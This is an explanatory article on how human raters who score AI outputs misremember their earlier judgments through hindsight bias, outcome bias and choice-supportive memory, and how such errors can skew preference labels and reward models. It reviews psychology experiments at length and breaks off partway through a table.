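# Errors in human feedback on AI when raters misremember their own judgments

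## How a changed memory becomes a feedback error

AI developers use human judgments to train and evaluate their models. Raters score answers, compare pairs of answers, or say whether an AI agent acted sensibly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version of a standard method, which is to get good oversight of a model and then use that oversight to improve it. The method assumes that the recorded judgment is the one the rater made. Since the 1970s, psychologists have found that people who learn how something turned out tend to misremember what they expected beforehand, mostly without noticing. When this happens to a rater, a wrong value can enter the record even though everyone has acted honestly.

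Suppose a rater reads a patch, a small change to a program's code, that an AI wrote to fix a bug, and estimates a 60% chance that it is sound. The next day the patch goes live and crashes the program. A week later a reviewer asks what the rater's estimate was before the crash, and the rater answers, in good faith, 45%. The 60% is the original judgment, made before the rater learned the outcome or saw anything further, and the 45% is the recalled judgment. If the reviewer replaces the recorded 60% with 45%, the record will wrongly show that the rater thought the patch was probably unsound before it crashed the program.

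### Four errors around one patch

The slip from 60 to 45 is an example of hindsight bias, in which people who have learned an outcome remember their earlier judgment as closer to that outcome than it was. The bias can also occur when raters who never gave an estimate learn the outcome and then try to work out what their estimate would have been.

Outcome bias is a different fault, in which a rater gives the outcome of a decision more weight than it deserves as evidence of the decision's quality. A rater might remember the 60% perfectly, and agree that going live at 60% was reasonable because the engineers could undo the change in a minute, but still mark the decision down because of the crash. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, isolated this effect by giving 20 students all the information the decision maker had. In one case a physician went ahead with a heart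 operation that kills 8% of patients. On a scale from −3 to 3, the students rated the decision 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when the patient died. The students had been told the risk and didn't need to guess it, so the difference came from the result itself. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, found the same effect among 692 people, including those who said that outcomes should not count.

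Lowering a score after a bad outcome is an error only when the change goes beyond what the outcome reveals. Baron and Hershey accept that a bad result is fair evidence when the judge does not know what the decision maker knew. If a crash reveals that the AI never ran the tests, a rater who lowers the score for that reason is reasoning well.

Researchers use these terms loosely. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight Bias* (Bernstein, Aßfalg and colleagues, 2016) lists outcome bias as another name for hindsight bias. Keeping the terms separate is useful for AI feedback because a stored copy of the original 60% reveals a false recollection but does not correct an unfair verdict.

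Choice-supportive memory means remembering the chosen option as better, or the rejected one as worse, than it was. It requires a choice but not an outcome. For example, a rater compares patch A with patch B and picks A, although only B came with tests. A month later, the rater remembers the tests as part of A. If A has crashed in the meantime, hindsight bias makes the rater remember being less confident in A, but choice-supportive memory makes the rater remember the patch itself as better than it was.

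Retrospective rationalization means explaining a judgment with reasons that were not the reasons for making it. Perhaps the rater skimmed the patch and went by how tidy the code looked. When asked after the crash, the rater says the error handling seemed thin. The error handling may really have been thin, but the claim that it influenced the estimate is false. That claim is hard to check because a rating form seldom records what the rater was thinking.

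### Measuring the shift

Psychologists measure hindsight bias in two main ways. In one, the memory design, they record a person's judgment, let the person learn the outcome, and then ask the person to recall the judgment. The patch example follows this design.

Blank, Musch and Pohl (2007), in *Hindsight Bias*, trace the method to a 1975 study by Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth. Just before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth asked people how likely various events were, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao or a visit to Lenin's tomb. Between two weeks and six months after the trips, they asked the same people to recall their predictions. People remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of another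 1975 paper, reports that events people had predicted were nearly impossible happened too often, but that almost none of the events they remembered rating as nearly impossible happened.

To compare shifts across questions, researchers divide the movement in memory by the distance it could have traveled to reach the outcome:

$$\text{relative shift} = \frac{\text{recalled} - \text{original}}{\text{outcome} - \text{original}}$$

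A failed patch counts as 0 and a sound one as 100, so the rater's shift is (45 − 60) / (0 − 60) = 0.25, which means the memory has moved a quarter of the way to the outcome. A value of 0 means no shift, 1 means the rater recalls the outcome itself as the original judgment, and a negative value means the memory moved away from the outcome. Kaida and Kaida (2023), in *Memory load of information encoded amplifies the magnitude of hindsight bias*, write the same ratio with both subtractions reversed and credit it to Hell and coworkers, who defined it in 1988. In their example, a person guesses that humans use 30 muscles to talk, learns that the answer is 72, and recalls a guess of 40, a shift of about 0.24.

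The ratio exaggerates small memory errors when the original judgment was close to the outcome. A rater who gave the failed patch 2% and recalls 5% is off by only three points, yet the formula returns −1.5. A few such cases can distort an average, and Kaida and Kaida dropped values beyond plus or minus 100% as outliers. For right-or-wrong feedback, *The Measurement of Individual Differences in Cognitive Biases* uses a cruder score that avoids the division: recalled confidence minus initial confidence, with the sign reversed when the answer was wrong. The rater in the earlier patch example gets +15 on that score.

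*Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* reports a result close to the patch case, from an experiment on how people decide when to rely on external reminders. When 399 participants recalled how confident they had been before a task, their memories had shifted toward how well they then performed. The effect was modest, at 0.36 standard deviations.

A gap between 60 and 45 does not prove that the crash caused it, because a rater who has forgotten the original number will guess. Researchers therefore include a control condition in which nobody learns the outcome before recall. Bernstein and colleagues write that people recall their answers to these control questions more accurately, and that their errors fall randomly toward or away from the correct answer. Bias is a shift toward the outcome beyond this random error.

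*Age Differences in Processes Underlying Hindsight Bias* (Pohl, Bayen and colleagues, 2018) tested 278 children and adults on 48 numerical questions, then asked for the same answers again 25 minutes later. The second time, participants were given the correct figure for two thirds of the questions, and the rest served as a control. Participants reproduced 49.8% of their answers exactly without the correct figure, and 48.6% or 45.5% with it, depending on how prominently it was presented. Seeing the figure therefore barely changed how often they remembered their answers, but it moved the answers they misremembered much further toward the truth. On an index where positive values mean movement toward the truth, these answers averaged 0.012 without the figure and 0.188 or 0.276 with it. An average that included the exactly remembered answers would not have separated the two effects.

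In AI feedback, ordinary forgetting may also move recalled ratings toward the outcome. Remembered percentages could well fade toward the middle of the scale, and 50 lies between the original rating of 60 and the outcome value of 0. Suppose raters who never hear of the crash recall 55% on average, while raters who do hear of it recall 45%. Then forgetting accounts for 5 of the 15 points, and the relative shift due to the outcome is about 0.17 instead of 0.25. A developer without the control group would overstate the bias by half.

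### When nobody recorded a first judgment

The other approach, the hypothetical design, compares people who know the outcome with people who do not. It goes back to Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, in which students read a passage of about 150 words on, for example, the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four endings was. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a sentence that presented one of the endings as true, whether or not it was. Students who were given no ending put the chance of a British victory at 33.8% on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four stories. In every one, students who had read that an ending happened rated it as more likely than students who were given no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

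Fischhoff acknowledges that this result alone could have an innocent explanation. A reader who learns that the Gurkhas won has learned something about mountain warfare and may properly revise the odds. So in a second experiment he asked students who had been told an ending to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates for that ending were still 9.2 points higher than those of students who did not know it. In a third experiment, students who had been told an ending guessed how uninformed fellow students had answered, and the difference was 8.7 points. The students did not, and perhaps could not, set the ending aside when asked.

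Later attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the successful replication, Chen and coworkers (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found an effect of 0.60 standard deviations. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the same experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no difference between the groups. When they pooled all comparisons in an exploratory analysis, the effect was 0.12. The size of the effect in this design is therefore quite uncertain.

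Fischhoff's students had made no earlier judgment, so they had to imagine one. A rater who gave 60% and later reports 45% is misremembering a real judgment, and the memory design, which asks people to recall what they said, is better evidence about that error. Different measures of hindsight bias can also move in opposite directions. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, participants' recalled expectations shifted 7.2 points toward the outcome, while their ratings of how foreseeable and how inevitable it was fell by 12.6 and 8.5 points. A team that asks its raters "did you see this coming?" will therefore not learn whether they remember their ratings correctly. The hypothetical design, which asks people to imagine their earlier judgment, also measures only a difference between groups. A developer can use it to infer that a batch of after-the-fact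 estimates is probably skewed, but not to recover any one rater's original estimate.

Fischhoff's experiments also provide indirect evidence about retrospective rationalization. He had students rate how relevant each fact in the passage was on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 4.28 among students who knew no ending, 5.78 among those who read of a British victory and 4.11 among those who read of a Gurkha victory. In the third experiment, students who were given an ending also offered more reasons for their estimates. Fischhoff guessed that knowing what happened helps people know where to look for reasons. The students had made no original judgment, so the experiments can't show people giving reasons that played no part in one. But the results suggest that an outcome changes which facts come to mind when a reviewer asks a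 rater to explain.

### From the rating to the reward model

Companies organize feedback differently, but a typical sequence is response shown, rating, comment, review or appeal, stored label, reward model.

The software shows the rater a request and one or more AI responses. Memory plays only a small part at this point, though a rater comparing two long patches will have forgotten some of the first by the end of the second. The rater then gives a score or chooses between responses. If the interface immediately saves this rating with the time, there is a record of the original judgment that doesn't depend on the rater's memory. But if the screen already shows test results or a user's complaint, the rater never forms a judgment independent of the outcome, and it can't be recovered later.

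Many forms ask for a comment on the rating. A rater who writes it right after rating more or less remembers the reasons, but one who writes it at the end of a shift, or in reply to a supervisor's query, has to reconstruct them and may rationalize the rating.

Raters rely most on memory during review or appeal, when someone sends an item back because two raters disagreed or a customer reported a failure. By then the rater often knows what happened or what others thought. Unless the form displays the saved rating, the rater can only answer "what did you think at the time?" from memory. If the rater edits the score at this stage, or the reviewer enters a corrected value, a database with a single field for the rating overwrites the earlier entry.

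The judgment that remains is stored as a label, which in training data is often a preference label, a record that a rater preferred one AI response to another. Labels tend to be coarser than the judgments behind them, so a small slip can have a large effect. If a team counts any estimate above 50% as approval, a slip from 60% to 45% changes the label from "accept" to "reject". Earlier answers can also be lost at this stage, even if the rating tool kept them, because a training file commonly has one row per comparison and no column for them.

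Developers then use the preference labels to train a reward model, which scores AI responses. They adjust the model until the responses that raters preferred tend to score higher, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference. The finished model scores responses that no person has read, and developers use those scores to train other models or to select among their outputs. One mistaken label will hardly matter among many thousands. Hindsight errors are more of a concern because they skew in the same direction, toward the outcome that occurred, so more data will not average them out.

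The original rating helps a developer measure how well people can judge a patch before they see it run, and so how far to trust them on patches whose results nobody will ever check. Once hindsight has revised the ratings, raters look more perceptive than they were. The revised 45% is closer to the truth than the original 60%, since the patch failed, but a developer who wants to train on whether patches work can use the crash itself as the label, which is easier to obtain and more accurate than a remembered estimate.

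### When the error leaves no trace

A memory error goes unnoticed when the original judgment is missing, because nobody stored it or a later entry overwrote it, and the rater sincerely reports the revised version. The record then holds only one number, perhaps with a comment that fits it, and the rater will vouch for both. Bernstein and colleagues explain that psychologists have not settled whether new knowledge erases the old memory or only makes it harder to reach. A good cue might help the rater recall the original 60% if the memory survives, but otherwise it can be recovered only from a stored copy.

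Other things can also put a 45 in the file.

| What happened | What the rater reports | What the rater believes the first estimate was |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere misremembering | "I said 45%" | 45% |
| Lying | "I said 45%" | 60% |
| Carelessness | 45%, typed without trying to recall | No firm belief |
| Reasoned change of mind | "I said 60%, and now I would say 45%" | 60% |

In each of these cases, a saved 60% shows that something changed, but not why. A liar has a motive, such as protecting a reputation for accuracy, and may respond to penalties or to the news that the company keeps the first rating. Careless answers should scatter without leaning toward the outcome, and a control group can show whether they do. Appeals for honesty do little to correct sincere misremembering, because the rater already believes the answer is honest. Pohl and colleagues told their participants not to let the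 correct figures influence them and to write down exactly what they had written before, but the answers still shifted.

A reasoned change of mind is not an error. A rater who rereads the patch, finds a bug and lowers the estimate to 45% has done useful work, and a good record would include both estimates and when each was made. A rater with hindsight bias may have the same opinion of the patch, and be just as right about it, but wrongly remembers forming it before the crash.

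## Players who misremember guesses made minutes earlier

Pohl and colleagues waited 25 minutes before asking people to recall their answers, and Fischhoff and Beyth waited up to six months. A reviewer may query an AI rating much sooner, perhaps while the rater still has the work open. In *'I would not have done that'*, Sawa, Cremer and colleagues (2026) tested people's memory for decisions they had made only minutes before. They ran three experiments with 500 players in two short online games and rewarded accurate recall.

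### Wrong clicks that disappeared

In the first game, players looked for black squares hidden in a six-by-six grid. Each round began with three or four black squares in view, and players knew that the others lay in clusters around them. They lost a point for every white square they clicked, and the round ended when they had found all the black ones. After four rounds, a bonus round showed the first grid again with every black square in view. Players had to repeat their original guesses, including mistakes, in the same order. They earned $2 for a successful repeat and $1 for a close one. Before starting, they had to pass a check that they understood the task.

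The 300 players in the analysis clicked an average of 13.78 white squares in the original round. In the repeat, a median of 2 minutes 13 seconds later, they clicked 8.61, more than a third fewer errors. Another 49 players stated a number before they saw the bonus round, and they remembered an average of 7.29 misses when they had made 12.49. This suggests the drop wasn't just due to players hurrying to finish or being unable to play badly with the answers in view.

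Sawa and colleagues had designed the game to test a different prediction, that later knowledge changes the memory of earlier decisions, but the results did not support it. For half the players, the grids in rounds two to four were symmetrical. These players learned to use the symmetry, and by the fourth round they made 7.83 misses, against 12.01 in the other group. If the prediction were right, they should also have remembered a better first round than the other group did. When the players repeated that round, those who had seen symmetrical grids made 8.33 misses and the others made 8.89, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .41).

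The researchers point out that the game also has a weakness. Good rounds are short, so a player who forgets some clicks looks the same as one who remembers doing well.

### Did the players notice?

Sawa and colleagues' data only partly support the claim in their abstract that the forgetting of wrong guesses "evades introspection". After the bonus round, they asked players whether they had clicked fewer white squares than in the original round, the same number or more. Sixty percent answered "fewer", which was true of the group as a whole, so most players knew that their repeat left errors out. The answers also tracked the number of misses in the repeat, which averaged 6.92 for players who answered "fewer", 9.42 for those who answered "the same" and 12.43 for those who answered "more".

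The other 40% provide better evidence of unawareness. Players who thought they had matched their original count fell 4.91 misses short of it, and those who thought they had exceeded it had roughly matched it. Both groups believed they had played better than they had. The paper's results section describes this as "only partial insight", which is more accurate than the phrase in the abstract.

A player who recalls eight of fourteen errors and knows that some are missing has an incomplete memory, while one who believes there were only eight has a false memory. An AI feedback form that collects only the earlier rating would record both kinds of answer the same way. Also asking raters whether they think their answer is right would catch some of the errors.

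### Choosing boxes twice

The second game removed the link between forgetting and playing well. On each of 60 trials, 100 players chose one of three boxes, each labeled with a word and a number from one to five. One box held gems worth a point each, and the other two held worthless stones. The number showed how many gems or stones were in the box. After each choice, the game revealed the contents of all three boxes. Players then repeated the same 60 trials and earned three points each time they made their original choice again. They had to choose exactly one box per trial, even if they didn't remember their original choice.

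Players repeated 66% of their choices, compared with the 33% expected from blind guessing. They did better on choices that had won gems (70%) than on choices that had won stones (63%). A further experiment with 100 new players and 50 trials gave almost the same result (69% and 62%).

This gap does not prove that people store successes in memory better than failures. Under a hidden rule, one of the three positions, such as the left, never held gems, and players gradually learned to avoid it. A player who has forgotten a choice and avoids that position when guessing what it was will match more old successes than old failures, because no success ever came from there. Every player also saw every outcome, so there was no control condition to show how well people remember choices whose results they never learned.

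The hidden rule was meant to test whether learning a general pattern changes memory for individual decisions. Players chose the position without gems on 25% of trials in the original game and 24% when repeating their choices, a drop that just reached statistical significance (p = .03). The timing of these choices is more informative. Players avoided the position more and more during the original game, but in the repeat they avoided it almost from the start, as if they had always known the rule.

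In the further experiment, Sawa and colleagues told players the rule before the repeat and marked in green the box that had held the gems. They reasoned that players who knowingly favored correct answers would do so even more with the answers on screen, whereas an unconscious confusion between "what I chose" and "what was right" should weaken, because players could now allow for it. The rule effect seemed to weaken. Players chose the bad position on 28% of trials originally and 26% in the repeat, which was no longer a significant drop (p = .16). Their gradual learning now also showed up in the repeat.

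The researchers take this as support for an unconscious origin, but the support is weak. The drop was about one percentage point in the experiment where it was significant and two in the experiment where it was not, which is little evidence that the marking made a difference. The gap between successes and failures should also have narrowed, but it stayed at seven points.

Players in this last experiment also rated each recollection on a sliding scale from "fully guessing" to "fully confident". Their ratings averaged 61 when they remembered their earlier choice correctly and 47 when they didn't, so they had some sense of which memories to trust. Among correct recollections, they were more confident about successes (64) than about failures (59). A supervisor who relies on the judgments a rater remembers confidently will therefore hear somewhat more about the successful ones.

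### What people report when they have forgotten

Sawa and colleagues looked at trials where a player had found gems but later chose a different box when trying to repeat the choice. The player could have mistakenly chosen either of two boxes, one in a position that never held gems and one in a position that sometimes did. Random errors would have split evenly between them, but players chose the position that never held gems only 40% of the time, and 38% in the further experiment, because they were avoiding a choice they knew by then made no sense.

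The numbers on the boxes had a similar influence. When players failed to repeat a choice, they picked the higher-numbered of the two remaining boxes 65% of the time, and 66% in the further experiment. This is a sensible way to play, since a higher number may mean more gems and there is no penalty for stones.

The researchers suggest that people who can't remember a decision make it again and report the result. This works well as long as they still decide the same way, but it goes wrong once they have learned something in between. On this account, a rater who has forgotten the score they gave a patch would score it again and report the new score as the old one.

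Whether the players mistook these answers for memories is less clear. A player who knows they have forgotten, and who earns points for a match, should also guess the most likely choice. Players were less confident in their wrong answers, which suggests that some were knowingly guessing. This makes little difference to the feedback record, because the form stores the answer as a recollection either way.

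### How large is hindsight bias?

Two meta-analyses estimated the size of hindsight bias by pooling the results of many studies. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991), in *The hindsight bias*, combined 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the outcome and the shift in judgment, which they called small. Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.36 to 0.42. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. With an effect of 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a judgment nearer to it than about 65% of people who don't.

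Both meta-analyses found larger effects for almanac questions, such as the length of a river, than for other material. Checking facts in AI answers resembles answering these questions, but judging whether an AI agent acted sensibly is closer to judging the case histories and real events for which Guilbault and colleagues found smaller effects. The estimate of 0.39 is therefore probably too high for raters who judge agents' actions.

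Experience may not protect raters either. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012), a review, notes that the 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to a smaller bias, but the 2004 one, which had more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation.

Some specialists now think the field has exaggerated how widespread the bias is. Blank, Kieslich and colleagues (2026), in *Does preregistration protect against hindsight bias?*, looked at scientists who register their predictions before running a study. If hindsight bias affects researchers and registration protects them, those who registered should find their results less expected afterwards than those who did not. Rubin, in *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias*, reports that the correlation between registering and finding the results expected was −0.01 among 351 people presenting posters at conferences. The presenters rated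 how expected their results had been rather than recalling a specific prediction, so this finding has little bearing on whether a rater will remember an estimate of 60%.

### Lost memories and biased reconstructions

A remembered guess can shift toward the correct answer in two ways. *Effects of dysphoria and induced negative mood on the processes underlying hindsight bias* (Groß and Bayen, 2017) gives the example of a woman who guesses that Agatha Christie wrote 54 detective stories, learns that the number is 66, and then recalls a guess of 58. Learning the answer may have stopped her from retrieving her original guess, which psychologists call recollection bias. Or she may have forgotten her guess anyway and worked out a plausible one with 66 in mind, which they call reconstruction bias.

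Erdfelder and Buchner (1998), in *Decomposing the hindsight bias*, introduced a model that estimates how much each process contributes. It belongs to a family called multinomial processing tree models, which treat an answer as the end of a path through several branching steps. In this one, a person who knows the outcome first tries to retrieve the original judgment and succeeds with probability $r_E$. A person who fails has to reconstruct it, and the outcome biases the reconstruction with probability $b$. The chance of a biased answer is therefore

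$$P(\text{biased}) = (1 - r_E) \times b$$

People who have not learned the outcome retrieve their judgment with probability $r_C$, so $r_C - r_E$ measures how much the outcome interferes with retrieval. Researchers estimate these probabilities by counting how often the recalled number equals the original, falls between the original and the correct answer, or falls elsewhere. The control questions help them account for matches and shifts that happen by chance. The full model has 13 such probabilities, including the probability that people report the correct answer as their own guess.

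In most studies, learning the outcome hardly interferes with people's retrieval of their earlier judgments. *Explaining individual differences in cognitive processes underlying hindsight bias* (Coolin, Erdfelder and colleagues, 2015) cites a review of 34 experimental conditions in which the probability of retrieving a judgment was on average 0.03 higher without the outcome ($r_C$) than with it ($r_E$). Suppose that people retrieve 50% of their judgments without the outcome and 47% with it, and that the outcome biases 40% of reconstructions. Then 21.2% of their answers are biased. If the outcome had not interfered with retrieval, the figure would still be 20%. Nearly all the bias in this example comes from judgments that people would have forgotten anyway.

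Dehn and Erdfelder (1998), in *What kind of bias is hindsight bias?*, tried to strengthen the interference by having people process their original estimates less deeply and by making the estimates harder to tell apart from the feedback. People remembered less overall after shallower processing, but the feedback still did not reduce their chance of retrieving an estimate. *Age differences in hindsight bias* (2019), a meta-analysis of nine studies, did find interference in both younger and older adults. The older adults also retrieved fewer judgments and were more likely to reconstruct them with a bias.

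A reminder may help the rater who gave the patch 60%. News of the crash seldom erases the memory of the rating, so some raters need only a good cue to recall it. Coolin and colleagues describe an experiment in which the outcome interfered less with recall when the situation resembled the one in which people had made their estimates. A reviewer could therefore reopen the patch on the original screen, with the original instructions and without the crash report.

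If a rater has forgotten the number, the same screen can at best help them reconstruct it more fairly. That may reduce the average bias across many raters, but it doesn't recover the 60%. A rater who was tired or in a hurry the first time may have given a number they would never reach by careful reconstruction.

### A by-product of learning

Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (2000), in another paper called *Hindsight Bias*, argue that the bias is a side effect of a useful process, in which people update what they know when they learn an outcome. If they later have to reconstruct an old judgment, they start from the updated knowledge because they no longer have the old version. For example, a rater who was unsure whether a patch had been properly tested hears about the crash and concludes that it had not. When asked for the earlier estimate, the rater starts from the view that the patch now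 seems poorly tested.

Hoffrage and colleagues turned this idea into a model in which people decide by a rule of thumb, using the best piece of evidence that separates the options. Across two studies, the model accounted for 75% of the cases in which a recalled judgment moved toward or away from the outcome. Helping people recall what they had known reduced the bias, as the theory predicts.

*Knowledge updating in real-world estimation* (Gross, Kreis and colleagues, 2023) provides further support. When people learned the true values of quantities they had estimated, such as countries' populations, they got better at estimating other items of the same kind. The researchers then showed that this improvement could itself cause hindsight bias, with people misremembering their estimates after learning the true values of other items.

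If this holds for AI feedback, hiding a patch's result from a rater may not stop the rater from misremembering how they rated it. A rater who hears over several weeks that tidy-looking patches often fail could misremember having been stricter with all of them. The evidence from the games is mixed. Learning about symmetry did not change what players remembered of the first grid, and learning about the bad position had a small effect at most.

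Developers shouldn't try to prevent the updating itself. Roese and Vohs say that knowledge gained in hindsight is useful for present and future decisions, but causes errors when people use it to judge what someone could have known earlier.

### Do warnings help?

Guilbault and colleagues found that studies in which researchers tried to reduce hindsight bias did not report smaller effects than other studies. Pohl and colleagues' instruction to ignore the correct answers did not prevent the bias either.

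Weber, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) got a more encouraging result in *Hindsight Bias in Forensic Mental Health Novices and Experts*. They asked 52 psychology students to read about a man who had killed his mother and to rate, from 0 to 100, the risk that he would reoffend after his release from prison. Students who read nothing more gave an average rating of 57. Those also told that he had gone on to commit a violent offense gave 78, but those then told to disregard this gave 64. The averages for 49 professionals in the same three conditions were 45, 50 and 45, with no significant differences.

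The groups were small, with only 16 students receiving the instruction. Nobody told the students who averaged 78 to ignore the new offense, so some may have thought they were supposed to use it. The instruction may have made the question clearer without correcting any bias. No one in the study had given an earlier rating, so it tested whether students could imagine not knowing about the offense, not whether they could remember their own judgments.

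Roese and Vohs recommend a technique called "consider the opposite", in which people explain how an outcome that did not happen could have happened. In one study they describe, physicians who knew the correct diagnosis of a case gave a reason why each of the competing diagnoses might have been true. This reduced their hindsight bias but did not remove it. Asking for too many reasons can backfire, because people who struggle to think of ten ways things could have gone differently tend to conclude that the actual outcome was inevitable. Roese and Vohs therefore advise stopping at two or three.

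Roese and Vohs call the technique consistently effective, which is hard to reconcile with the 2004 meta-analysis. This may be because the meta-analysis averaged good methods with poor ones. Even a good method has limited use for correcting a record. A reviewer could ask the rater for two ways the patch might have worked, which would probably make the rater less sure that the crash was foreseeable. This would move the recalled 45% upward, but nothing in the technique would make it stop at 60%.

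### What carries over to AI raters

The box game is similar to rating AI outputs in that players made a long series of small, similar decisions, received feedback and slowly picked up a pattern. Even if a team asks raters about their judgments the same day and pays a bonus for accurate recall, the answers may therefore be unreliable. Asking raters how sure they are could help identify errors, since players were less confident when they were wrong.

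The size of the effect may differ for raters. Players had little reason to choose one box over another, so they had little to help them remember their choices. A rater who has read a patch closely and written a comment has more to go on, and Roese and Vohs note that people who process a question and their answer more thoroughly recall the answer better. But a rater may have to remember a judgment for weeks instead of minutes. Many raters never learn how an output turned out, so they may forget their ratings but have no outcome to shift their memories toward. The seven-point gap also reflects how many choices players managed to repeat, not movement along a rating scale, so we can't use it to predict how far a rater's memory of a 60% rating will shift.

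## Choosers who misremember the options they compared

Choice-supportive memory can affect even raters who never learn how the responses they compared turned out. The rater who credited patch A with patch B's tests made an error of source memory, the memory of where content came from.

*Misremembrance of Options Past* (Mather, Shafir and Johnson, 2000) found that people's memory of which option had which feature tends to favor the option they chose. Students chose between two job candidates, two blind dates or two roommates, each with good and bad features. One roommate was "good at resolving conflicts" but often passed out drunk at parties, while the other had a car to lend but left dirty laundry around. After 5 or 45 minutes of other tasks, the students went through a list of features, some of them new, and said whether each had belonged to the first option, the second or neither.

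### Scoring a biased memory

The researchers first calculated how far each student's answers favored option A:

$$F_A = (P_A + N_B) - (N_A + P_B)$$

Here $P_A$ and $P_B$ are the shares of positive features the student attributed to A and B, and $N_A$ and $N_B$ are the shares of negative features. Suppose a rater attributes 60% of the good features to patch A and 30% to patch B, and 40% of the bad features to A and 50% to B. The result is (0.6 + 0.5) − (0.4 + 0.3) = 0.4.

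This number could be positive without any bias if A is simply the better patch, so the researchers subtracted the average for everyone who had seen the same pair and divided by the standard deviation. If the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.5, the rater gets 0.6. They reversed the sign for people who chose B. The result, called the asymmetry score, is positive when people's memories favor their own choice more than other people's memories do. If choice and memory were unrelated, the scores would average zero.

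| Scenario | Students | Delay | Asymmetry score | Score for new features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job candidates | 142 | 5 min | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Blind dates | 75 | 45 min | 0.22 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Roommates, first group | 77 | 45 min | 0.35 | 0.21 (not significant) |
| Roommates, second group | 172 | 5 min | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| Roommates, asked to reject one | 207 | 5 min | 0.28 | 0.21 |

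These scores are not on the same scale as the 0.39 that Guilbault and colleagues found for hindsight bias. In the second roommate group, 88 students chose one roommate and 84 chose the other. Because the split was nearly even, a score of 0.44 means the two sets of students differed by about 0.88 standard deviations in how much their memories favored one roommate over the other.

When students in this group recognized a feature, they still attributed it to the correct roommate 82% of the time if it was positive and 87% if it was negative. The bias was stronger for positive features (0.48) than for negative ones (0.20), and the other scenarios showed the same pattern. A rater who chose patch A is therefore more likely to credit it with B's tests than to blame B for A's bug.

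### Memories of features nobody saw

The new features help rule out the explanation that students remembered their chosen roommate's good points better because they had read them more closely. "Interesting to talk to", for example, was on the memory test but in neither description, so nobody could have paid attention to it while choosing. If students who thought they recognized it tended to attribute it to the roommate they had picked, at least part of the bias must have arisen after the choice. Mather and colleagues suggest that when people can't remember where a good feature came from, they assume the option they chose was the better one and attribute the feature to it. However, the new-feature result was significant in only three of the five groups.

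Henkel and Mather (2007), in *Memory attributions for choices*, tested this explanation more directly by changing what people believed they had chosen. Students made five choices, between cars, apartments and so on, and came back a week later for memory tests. On each test, the researchers circled the option the student had picked, except that for two of the five choices they circled the wrong one. The students' memories favored the circled option just as much when the circle was wrong (0.50) as when it was right (0.47). Closer attention while choosing can't explain this, because that would have made them favor the option they really picked.

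The analysis covered only the 48 of 61 students who expressed no doubt about the false reminders and wrote down reasons for the choices they had not made. Their memories were also weak after a week, which left a lot of room for their beliefs about what they had chosen to influence what they remembered. Even with a correct reminder, they attributed only about 60% of the features they recognized to the right option, when guessing would give about half.

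Features that fitted the supposed choice also felt more vivid to the students. Even for features they had never seen, they rated clarity at 3.02 out of 5 when the feature fitted and 2.77 when it didn't. In Sawa and colleagues' box game, players' confidence gave some indication of which memories were right. A rater's vivid memory of a response's strengths may be less informative, because believing the response was better can make the memory more vivid.

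People seem to need a reason to think their option was better. *Choice-Supportive Misremembering* (Lind, Visentini and colleagues, 2017) reviews an experiment in which 94 students either chose houses, roommates and cars or had them assigned by the researchers. Only those who chose showed the bias. In another study, people favored an assigned option if the researchers had told them the assignment was in their best interest. A rater who has to defend a trusted colleague's label could therefore show the same bias as the colleague.

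### Distortion while still choosing

The bias may also begin before the choice. *Predecisional Information Distortion* (DeKay, 2015) describes experiments in which people see one piece of information at a time, rate it and say which option they currently prefer. Once they lean toward an option, they rate new information about it more favorably than people who are not choosing do, and they often rate information about its rival less favorably. They do this even when both options have the same feature, such as two apartments with newly renovated interiors. Changing the order of the information can shift the share of people who choose an option by 20 to 30 percentage points.

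*Proleader and antitrailer information distortion and their effects on choice* (DeKay, Miller and colleagues, 2014) reports four experiments on choosing apartments in which these distorted ratings predicted people's later memory errors. It concludes that people had taken in a distorted version of the facts from the start. *Biased Information Encoding Influences Both Gist and Verbatim Post-Decision Memory* (Falco, Erford and DeKay, 2019) tested people's recall of exact figures. The ratings people gave while choosing predicted the direction of bias in the figures they recalled, but their final choice did not. Personal taste might explain part of this link, since the researchers adjusted the ratings only for the average of a group that made no choice.

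This work also weakens the argument from new features. Gray and DeKay (2022) had 376 people rate apartments and roommates feature by feature, choose, and then take a memory test that included features they had not seen. People's ratings of related features predicted which option they would falsely credit with a new feature. Among people who made the same choice, each extra rating point in an option's favor raised the odds of a false memory favoring it by 31%. Someone who liked an apartment's kitchen while choosing may later "remember" a dishwasher that was never listed. An impression formed during the choice can therefore shape memory even for features people never saw and so could not have paid attention to.

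Distortion during the choice cannot explain the effect of Henkel and Mather's false reminders, so distortion probably occurs both during the choice and afterwards. In AI feedback, the two kinds need different remedies. If a rater misreads response B because A has already made a good impression, the error is part of the original judgment, and a perfect record will preserve it. If the error arises later, the rater can correct it by rereading both responses.

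### How strong is the evidence for each kind of error?

Lind and colleagues found only 12 papers that met their criteria and sorted the errors into four kinds. In the examples below, a hypothetical rater has picked patch A.

| Kind of error | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Credits A with tests that came with B | Solid when people match listed features to options |
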